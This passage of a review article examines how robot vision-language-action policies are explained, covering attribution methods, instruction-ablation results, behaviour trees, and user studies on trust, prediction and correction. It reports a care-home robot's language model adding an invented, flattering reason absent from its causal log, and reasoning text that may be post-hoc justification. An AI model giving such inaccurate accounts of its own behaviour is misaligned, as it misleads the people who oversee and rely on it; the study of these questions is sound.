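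The researchers divide the credit for success among the inputs using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the success rate. Suppose success depends on an early camera image and the instruction. With neither, the robot always fails. It succeeds 10% of the time with only the image, 30% with only the instruction, and 90% with both. The image contributes 10 percentage points if it is added first and 60 if it is added second, for an average of 35. The instruction contributes 30 if first and 80 if second, for an average of 55.

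Four inputs and five phases give 20 blocks and about a million combinations of blocks. Kim and Park sample 128 orders, which still takes 2,688 runs per task.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to the next. In tasks that required different goals in the same scene, for example, the instruction mattered most at the start, and the wrist camera and the robot's position became more important later. Removing the top-ranked blocks also harmed performance more than removing those with the largest immediate effect on the arm's movement. The size of a block's immediate effect evidently does not always show how serious the later consequences of removing it will be.

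The method also handles inputs that can substitute for each other. Among such pairs, the later input raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points when the earlier one was available and by 8.2 points when it was not. Testing inputs one at a time would underestimate the effect of both, just as removing obstacles one at a time fails to explain a crash that either of two obstacles could have caused.

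These results are causal, but they are expressed in engineering terms, and Kim and Park state that their phases are not semantic labels. "The wrist camera mattered in phase 3" may help an engineer, but an operator would rather hear "I needed to see the handle". A program that erases objects from images could turn the blocks into symbols by removing only the glass from both cameras' images during one phase. The outcome measure would also have to change from task success to the closest distance to the glass, because a robot that ignores the glass still delivers the pepper.

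The instruction is the one input that already consists of symbols. An operator who asks for the soup and gets the soup will naturally suppose that the request was the reason. Grant and colleagues tested this by giving five models an empty instruction. The table gives success rates for four of them on two types of task. In the object tasks, the scene largely shows what to do, while in the goal tasks it leaves several possibilities open:

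| Model | Object tasks, correct instruction | Object tasks, none | Goal tasks, correct instruction | Goal tasks, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |

The instruction would be a poor explanation of what OpenVLA-OFT does on the object tasks, since the robot does nearly the same without one. On the goal tasks, that explanation is much more accurate. The fifth model, SmolVLA, failed every object task without an instruction, so no general claim about whether these models follow instructions would be correct for all of them.

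Testing with an empty instruction is imprecise because it removes every word at once. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026, October) changed particular words instead. They replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms or more general terms, swapped directions such as "left" and "right", and substituted objects that were not in the scene. They tested these changes on 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO and measured how the movements predicted by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 changed. The robot did not carry out the movements, so the study does not show how the changes affect whole runs.

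Both models reacted strongly to directions and to an empty instruction, but naming an absent object had little effect. In GR00T N1.7, it made about as much difference as using a synonym for the right object. This is a bad sign for explaining the policies in an operator's vocabulary, because it suggests that "left" influences the arm more than the name of the object to pick up.

A model's reaction to the word "left" does not prove that it understands the word. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration. When the instruction is changed from "left" to "right", a model that understands it should depart from that demonstration, but a confused model might too. They acknowledge this and propose running the robot to see which way it goes.

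They also examined where in the action module the words take effect. The exact method, activation patching, copies activations from the run with the normal instruction into one layer of the run with the changed instruction and measures the difference. Because this is slow, they mostly used a faster approximation based on derivatives. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.95. For π0.5 the correlation was only 0.09, and for directions the approximation gave the opposite sign. Their map of where π0.5 processes language is therefore much less certain than the one for GR00T.

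### Policies that write down what they will do

Designers can require a robot to produce a readable policy before it moves, instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards. In *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*, Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with 12 billion weights to write behaviour trees. The model receives a photograph, a request such as "stack the yellow block on the blue one", and a list of the objects with their positions. It then builds a tree from four actions, such as moving to a position and closing the gripper, and four checks, such as whether the gripper holds an object.

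All the training data were synthetic. A simulator drew 10,000 tables, and a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote a request and a tree for each. On 20 new requests with real photographs, every tree worked, though so few trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in seven. Gemini 3 Flash also succeeded every time after seeing one example tree, so the training mainly gave the same skill to a smaller model that can run locally.

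The tree causes the behaviour by design, because the robot executes it. Without the step that opens the gripper, the gripper stays closed. Love and colleagues' method for explaining behaviour trees could also answer questions such as "Why did you go up first?" But the tree doesn't explain why the model produced it. If the robot picks up the wrong block, the operator can find the wrong name in the tree, but finding out why it is there means examining the neural network, which is as opaque as before.

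Other systems write ordinary sentences. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), one model receives an image of the scene and writes its reasoning, followed by a command. A second model turns the command into movements for five steps, and then the cycle repeats. The commands can name a task ("put the carrot in the pot"), a smaller step ("reach for the carrot"), a motion ("move left") or points in the camera image.

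The evidence for the command differs from the evidence for the reasoning, although the two look alike to an operator. The second model receives only the command and the image, so the reasoning can influence it only through the command. People can also test the command by changing it. When a person wrote the commands, at most one every two seconds, the robot completed nearly all the tasks.

The reasoning is less well founded. To create training examples, Chen and colleagues showed Gemini the start of each recorded step and asked it why the step was needed. A person had already made the movement for reasons nobody recorded, so Gemini's answers are, in Miller's terms, justifications rather than explanations. A model that imitates them learns to write plausible reasons.

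Removing the reasoning lowered the robot's performance, which is some evidence that the reasoning helps but doesn't show that its content matters. The extra text might help only by giving the model more computation before it outputs a command, or training on written reasoning might improve the model whether or not it writes any later. Two of the rival methods in the comparison rely on this second effect by learning from written reasoning and then acting without producing any.

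A direct test would be to edit the reasoning itself, as Manalu and colleagues did with driving models. Suppose the model writes "a glass is in the way" and then "move right". If the experimenter changes the first sentence to "the way is clear" and the model still writes "move right", the sentence about the glass was not the reason for the command. In a two-part robot, the test is easy to run because the experimenter can count changes in the command before the arm moves.

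The first model may also be wrong about why the second behaves as it does. In one run, the robot missed a hammer, and the reasoning model wrote that the robot kept confusing the hammer with a vegetable. It then commanded a move up and to the right. The diagnosis was a guess based only on images of what the arm did, and the correction may work even if that guess is wrong.

### Does readable structure have to cost capability?

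Making a robot act only through a list of symbols can limit it, because it cannot do what the list leaves out. When Chen and colleagues restricted the reasoning model to naming subtasks, it could detect that the robot was reaching for the wrong object, but it could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the robot made the same mistake again.

Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Success fell from 68.0% to 34.8% at the best layer and to zero at a middle layer, although the features there accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the activations. Small errors can push a movement into the wrong action bin, and the robot often stalled as a result. A list of features can therefore account for nearly all the variation and still omit information needed to control the arm.

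The same replacement barely affected π0.5, whose success rate stayed above 95% at every layer tested, probably because its continuous movements tolerate small errors better. The loss in OpenVLA therefore comes at least partly from how that model encodes actions, and is not a general consequence of using readable features. Researchers can also avoid the loss by adding only the change they want to the original activations, as Jin and colleagues did in their other experiments.

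The best evidence that structure can even help comes from Chen and colleagues' comparison on a real robot arm. Their two-part system did better than OpenVLA and π0.5 trained on the same demonstrations, and better than three earlier methods that used written reasoning. The gains were largest on tasks with unfamiliar objects or motions. The system worked about equally well whether they built the lower part from OpenVLA or π0.5.

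The comparison controls for the demonstrations and the type of model, but automatic labelling had expanded 38,000 task descriptions into nearly 2 million commands, and the system uses two large models instead of one. The extra labels and computation may account for part of the gain. Even without written reasoning, the system did far better than the ordinary OpenVLA, so most of that improvement seems to come from the richer commands.

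No single type of command worked best in every case. Motions worked best for spatial relations, and points in the image worked best for objects whose names the robot didn't know. This is evidence against a small fixed vocabulary, but not against symbols. The most useful command is also not always the most readable. "Pick up the object at [212, 147]" means little to an operator who can't see the image, though an operator who can see it can easily click on the object.

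Adami and colleagues decline to compare their behaviour trees with vision-language-action models because the trees output logical steps and the models output movements. That is a reason not to compare the outputs, but researchers could give both kinds of robot the same 20 requests and check where the blocks end up. The comparison would have to allow for the object positions and ready-made actions that the trees rely on. Without it, the trees' perfect score shows that structure is enough for stacking blocks, but does not show that structure has no drawbacks in other tasks.

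The two sides are partly talking about different layers. Chen and colleagues put a readable layer on top of the opaque policy and left the details of the movement to the model below. This arrangement works well for getting tasks done, and the evidence suggests that it need not reduce success. But a command such as "move the pepper to the salt" doesn't specify how far to stay from the glass, so the lower model determines the distance. In a behaviour tree, the software that moves the arm likewise determines the path between two positions. A designer could add "stay 20 centimetres from glasses" to either vocabulary, once somebody has discovered that the teacher wants it.

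## Do these explanations help the people who receive them?

Angelov and colleagues did not test their explanations on operators. They could check that "look out for glass-like objects" matched the instructions they had given a demonstrator, but not whether a reader could use that advice. Evidence on that has to come from experiments with other robots and other kinds of explanation.

Those experiments measure three different outcomes: whether an explanation makes people trust the robot more or feel more satisfied, whether it helps them predict what the robot will do, and whether it helps them correct it. An operator who is told that the arm avoids glasses, when it really avoids napkins, may trust it more but predict its behaviour less accurately. Another operator may predict that the arm will hit a glass but not know what to demonstrate to prevent it. More trust is also not always better,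 since the robot may be about to break something.

### Trust and satisfaction

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. They recorded 64 demonstrations with a glove that measures force, and trained two models on them. A symbolic planner learned which sequences of actions, such as push, twist and pull, open a bottle. A neural network, the haptic model, used the forces on the gripper to choose the next action. The robot succeeded significantly more often with both models together than with either alone. The haptic model did better than the planner on the most difficult cap, which must be pinched at particular points.

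The researchers then showed 150 people, in five groups of 30, one video of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing. One group saw only the videos. The other four groups each saw an addition to the videos, which was either a live display of the planner's steps, a live display of the forces, both displays, or a short text at the end saying why the robot had succeeded or failed. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new attempt without explanation and repeatedly predicted the next action from eight options.

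The table compares each group with the one that saw only the videos. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect.

| Explanation | Trust | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and forces | Higher (p = 0.019) | Better (p = 0.002) |
| Steps only | Higher (p = 0.027) | Better (p = 0.004) |
| Forces only | No significant difference | No significant difference |
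| Text at the end | No significant difference | Better (p = 0.036) |

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the components that raise trust the most need not be the ones that contribute most to performance. The forces helped the robot with difficult caps, but displaying them did not raise trust. The conclusion is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. Trust did not differ significantly between the group that saw the forces and the group that saw the steps, so the experiment does not show that steps raise trust more than forces do. Five groups also allow ten pairwise comparisons, and a strict correction for that many would require a p-value below 0.005, which two of the prediction results meet but none of the trust results do.

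All five groups watched the same robot, so a higher trust rating did not mean a more accurate one. Comparing the ratings with how often the robot opened each bottle, which the researchers had measured, would have shown which group trusted it about the right amount. Without that comparison, a designer might display only the plan, winning trust while hiding the forces that determine whether the cap comes off.

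*Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025) describes a retirement-home robot that logs each event with its direct causes. When someone asks why the robot did something, the software looks up the event and guesses from the question's wording whether the person is a resident, a relative or a technician. A language model then rewrites the logged causes to suit that role. When 30 people made up questions for each role, the software guessed the role correctly for 76 of the 90 questions.

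The same 30 people, mostly staff of a university electronics department, chose their favourite among four explanations for each of 12 combinations of event and role. All four versions contained the logged causes, and they differed in what else the language model had received:

| Given to the language model | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Causes only | 6% |
| Causes and the question | 6% |
| Causes and the role | 16% |
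| Causes, the question and the role | 72% |

The last version was the most popular in all 12 cases, but some of the other versions contained obvious mistakes. When a relative asked why Alberto had chosen from the menu, the version without the question greeted Alberto instead of the relative, and nobody picked it. So participants were partly choosing an answer addressed to the right person. They were also judging on behalf of residents and relatives, who might have chosen differently.

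One of the explanations participants preferred included a detail that was not in the log. When a relative asked the robot why it had started moving around, it answered that it was looking for ways to help, perhaps by reminding the father of his medication schedule. The log recorded only that the robot had finished a request and was moving to random places in search of something to do. Even so, 87% of participants preferred the embellished answer, and 10% chose the curt version closest to the log. The causal log is supposed to keep the explanations factually correct, but it cannot do so if the language model is free to add details that are not in it.

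### Predicting what the robot will do

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes software that explains the actions of a program that learned the strategy game StarCraft II by trial and error. The researchers drew a graph by hand showing how four actions affect nine variables, and the software learned the equations for those effects while the program trained. To explain an action, the software follows the arrows from it to the program's goals and reports the first and last links. If someone asks why the program did not build barracks, the software compares the chain for building barracks with the chain for the action the program took, and reports where they differ. In the paper's example, it answers that the program was aiming for more supply depots in order to destroy more units and buildings.

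The experiment had 120 participants in four groups. They watched five clips of the game, and three of the groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions about them. All participants then saw eight new clips and predicted the program's next action in each, scoring two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

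| Explanation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables ("this action is likely to increase that variable") | 8.97 |
| Causal, with actions broken into smaller steps | 10.20 |
| Causal | 10.90 |

People made significantly better predictions with the simpler causal explanations than with no explanation (p = 0.006) or with the relevant variables (p = 0.034). The more detailed causal explanations did not significantly improve predictions over either of these, which agrees with Miller's view that a longer list of causes is not a better explanation.

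This experiment is more informative than most because it compares two kinds of explanation. However, the other version's statement, "this action is likely to increase that variable", is already causal. The causal version added the action's goal and, for "why not" questions, a contrast with the alternative. The result is therefore better evidence that goals and contrasts help than that causal content does.

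People in the causal group rated their explanations as more complete, more satisfying and closer to having enough detail than people in the relevant-variables group did. They were also better at predicting the program, but did not report understanding it better. The groups did not differ significantly on any of four ratings of trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take longer to develop, or that their program wasn't a trustworthy player.

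The graph describes how actions affect the game, not how the program's neural network chooses among them, so it explains the choice only if the program pursues its goals sensibly. The researchers checked this by using the learned equations to predict the program's actions. The predictions were right 95% of the time in StarCraft, but only 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose actions, like those of a robot arm, are continuous movements rather than choices from a list.

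An explanation's format can matter even when its content stays the same. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, gave 231 people the complete rules followed by a simulated self-driving car in one of four forms: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented text, or a short program of if-else statements. The rules were the car's actual policy, so all four forms were faithful to it.

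Participants watched four clips of the car on a motorway and predicted its next actions, first without the explanation and then with it. They also stated their confidence, which the researchers converted into a number c from 0.2 to 1. The score was

Σ c_after · δ_after − Σ c_before · δ_before

where δ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and the sums run over the four clips. If someone was wrong with a confidence of 0.6 before the explanation and right with 0.8 after it, that clip adds 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 to the score. The measure thus rewards people for becoming surer when they are right and less sure when they are wrong.

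People predicted about 1.1 more of the four clips correctly with the tree than with the ordinary text, and about 1.3 more than with the simplified text. Their confidence-weighted scores were also higher with the tree and the program than with the simplified text. But they rated the simplified text as more useful than either, so choosing a format by perceived usefulness would have meant picking the one furthest behind the tree in correct predictions. Trust did not differ significantly between the formats.

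These results varied with people's computing experience. The less they had, the better they predicted with the simplified text relative to the tree and the program. More experienced people also saw less advantage in text over programs. Both effects are relative, so they do not show that beginners should receive text. Only 46 participants reported any computing experience, which they rated themselves. Even so, the results suggest that explanations meant for care providers should not be tested on engineers.

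Tambwekar and Gombolay also varied participants' first impression of the car. Half first watched a video in which it reached the finish, and half watched one in which it crashed, although the same policy drove it in both. Seeing the crash made people like the car less but did not affect how well they used the explanation.

Another way to help people predict what a robot will do is to teach them its policy. In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) borrows a technique from mathematics lessons, where pupils find and correct the mistake in a worked answer. Participants learned how two robots move around small grids. One robot delivers a package while avoiding mud, and the other can pick up a skateboard to save energy. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other features, so participants had to work out from demonstrations what each was worth to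 the robot.

There were three groups, which saw the same demonstrations but practised differently:

- The control group predicted the robot's path on a new grid.
- The self-explanation group also wrote down their reasoning.
- The erroneous-example group saw a wrong path, explained the mistake and then gave the right path.

Most of the wrong paths were errors that participants commonly made in an earlier study. In Miller's terms, they are foils, chosen because many people expect them.

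The experiment began with 39 people, and 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours after the first. The data supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they predicted the best path, how costly their errors were, how much they felt they had learned or how taxing they found it. Between the two tests, the control group got slightly worse and the other two improved. Narayan takes this as a sign that the techniques help people remember, but differences of this size would often arise by chance (p = 0.59 for correct paths and 0.23 for the cost of errors). The cost of errors fell most in the self-explanation group, where only eight of the original 13 people came back.

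Of the 25 people who had to explain themselves in writing, 15 mostly weighed benefits against drawbacks. One wrote that fetching a green shape was "not worth it" because of the longer route. These 15 did better in both tests than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal. Perhaps this way of reasoning helps, or perhaps people who are good at such puzzles tend to reason this way. Either way, people formed symbolic explanations of the robot for themselves, even when the symbols had no everyday meaning.

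### Correcting the robot

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested whether explanations help people correct a robot's failure. A simulated robot had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and it could fail for six reasons, such as an object being out of reach or hidden from the camera. For a hidden object, the shortest explanation was "Robot could not find the object." A fuller one added "because the object is hidden from view". Two further versions also mentioned the robot's last successful action, and a fifth group of participants received no explanation.

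Each participant named the cause and a remedy for six failures without an explanation, and then for 12 more under their assigned condition. The researchers measured the improvement from the first set to the second. They analysed results from 70 people, excluding another ten who had diagnosed every failure correctly before receiving any explanation, assuming they were not novices.

People whose explanation included a "because" clause improved more at naming the cause than people who received no explanation (p = 0.001) or an explanation without the clause (p = 0.014). This is almost inevitable, since the clause states the cause. Choosing the remedy is a fairer test. On that test, the clause helped compared with no explanation (p = 0.007), but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over an explanation without it. An earlier version of the work, *Explainable AI for System Failures*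 (2020), reported an advantage over both no explanation and an explanation without the clause.

The fullest explanation, which included the clause and the last successful action, helped people choose remedies mainly for faults inside the robot, which the pictures did not show. This makes sense because people can see that a carton is out of reach, but they have to be told about a software fault.

In a second experiment with 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations from the robot's internal state. The researchers trained ten networks and used the best one. On average, the ten gave the right explanation 82% of the time in an office they had not seen in training. People who received the network's explanations were much better at naming causes than people who received none (p = 0.0005), though the benefit for remedies was uncertain (p = 0.06). Das and colleagues conclude that the network's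 explanations were as effective as handwritten ones, but with only 12 to 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two. The averages also do not show what people did when the network named the wrong cause, which is when an operator is most likely to apply the wrong remedy.

Nobody in those experiments had to repair anything. Merker and colleagues went further by having 12 people teach a real robot arm. Their robot carries coffee past a laptop and cannot determine whether its teacher doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention, so they have it ask the teacher.

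The software chooses what to ask about by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, since people tend to let a feature vary when they neglect it. It compares this variation with that in demonstrations from simulated teachers who do or do not care about the feature. It then names the neglected feature, in a sentence such as "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations that focus on it. During learning, it gives the new demonstrations a high attention weight for that feature and a low one for the others.

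In the user study, the researchers skipped the detection step and ensured that any feature the robot named was the right one. Participants knew the four goals in advance: keep the mug upright, stay low over the table, keep away from electronics, and keep away from people. Each person taught the robot under three conditions, giving three demonstrations for each of two tasks. In one condition the robot only asked for demonstrations, in another it first showed how it would currently move, and in the third it named the feature.

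The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward. In the table, 1 would be the whole range between the worst and best paths in the test set:

| Condition | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No information | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its movement | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 |
| Robot names the feature, but learning ignores this | −0.017 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than the other two conditions, where the extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse. The gain is small, about 4% of the range, and the last row shows where it came from. When the software treated all features alike, the demonstrations people gave after hearing the name were no more useful than the others. When the researchers applied the attention weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

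The benefit cannot be credited to the weighting alone, because the robot can use the weights only if it can identify what the person was concentrating on, and it can do so because it has just asked. The word "laptop" helped less by improving the person's movements than by determining how the robot interpreted them. Theories of explanation mostly overlook this use of symbols because they focus on what the listener learns.

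When the robot named a feature, people became less careful about the features it had not mentioned, as one would expect if they were following the request. But their average distance from the named object hardly changed, and it varied much more from person to person. Merker and colleagues found that "distance to the laptop" had two reasonable readings. Some people demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others kept as far away as they could. A symbol can pick out the right feature and still leave the operator unsure what to show. "Look out for glass-like objects" also leaves the distance unspecified, which is why Angelov and colleagues went on to estimate distances.

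People did not find teaching significantly less work when the robot named the missing feature. Five of the 12 participants preferred this explanation, five preferred to see the robot's movement and two preferred no information. Those who saw the movement often misjudged which feature was missing, but some liked having a concrete path that they could correct. Showing the path and naming the feature together might suit both groups, and would also make it clearer in which direction the robot is wrong.

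Merker and colleagues' robot asks about preferences that the teacher has but did not demonstrate, whereas Angelov and colleagues looked for preferences that the teacher demonstrated but had not stated. If a teacher always steered around glasses without noticing, the demonstrations would vary very little, so the robot would have nothing to ask about. Merker and colleagues also use a language model to discard features that a typical person would consider unnecessary for the task. This avoids pointless questions about forks and apples, but it would also discard a personal habit that most people don't share.

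### Is it the causes and symbols that help?

An experiment that compares giving people an explanation with giving them none cannot show whether the explanation itself helps. People who receive one also get more information, spend longer on the task and have their attention drawn to something relevant, so any sensible hint might have helped them as much.

The comparisons between explanations only slightly narrow down whether the causes or the symbols help. The "because" clause in the failure experiments comes closest to a clean test of causes, since the rest of the sentence stayed the same, but its benefit for choosing remedies is uncertain. The decision-tree study doesn't test symbols, because all four formats used the same ones. The medicine-bottle study compared symbols with a display of raw forces and found no significant difference. People misjudged what was missing when they were shown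 the robot's movement instead of being given the name of the feature. This is the best evidence here that a word can help in a way a demonstration cannot, although the researchers had made sure that the word was correct.

None of these experiments deliberately gave some people a false explanation. That would be the most direct way to find out whether faithfulness matters to the outcomes, and the glass and the napkin offer a way to do it. Suppose that a robot has trained on the 40 tables where the two always appear together, and has learned to avoid napkins. Operators watch it on some of these tables, and each of four groups hears something different:

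- Nothing.
- "The arm takes a detour on half of the tables."
- "The arm takes a detour because of the napkin."
- "The arm takes a detour because of the glass."

As a control, the second group hears a true sentence about the robot that names no cause. The fourth group hears a false cause that sounds more sensible than the true one.

Everyone then rates how much they trust the robot, predicts the arm's path on tables with only a glass or only a napkin, and sets up one new table to teach the robot to avoid glasses. The most useful choice is a table with a glass and no napkin, because the robot has never seen one and would currently go straight past the glass. If the fourth group trusts the robot as much as the third but predicts its path less accurately, trust ratings do not show whether an explanation is true. If the third group chooses the glass-only table no more often than the second, knowing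 the cause has not helped people correct the robot.

Such an experiment needs more people than most of the experiments above had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, researchers need about 64 people in each group, or 256 across four groups. The largest group in the erroneous-example study had 14 people.
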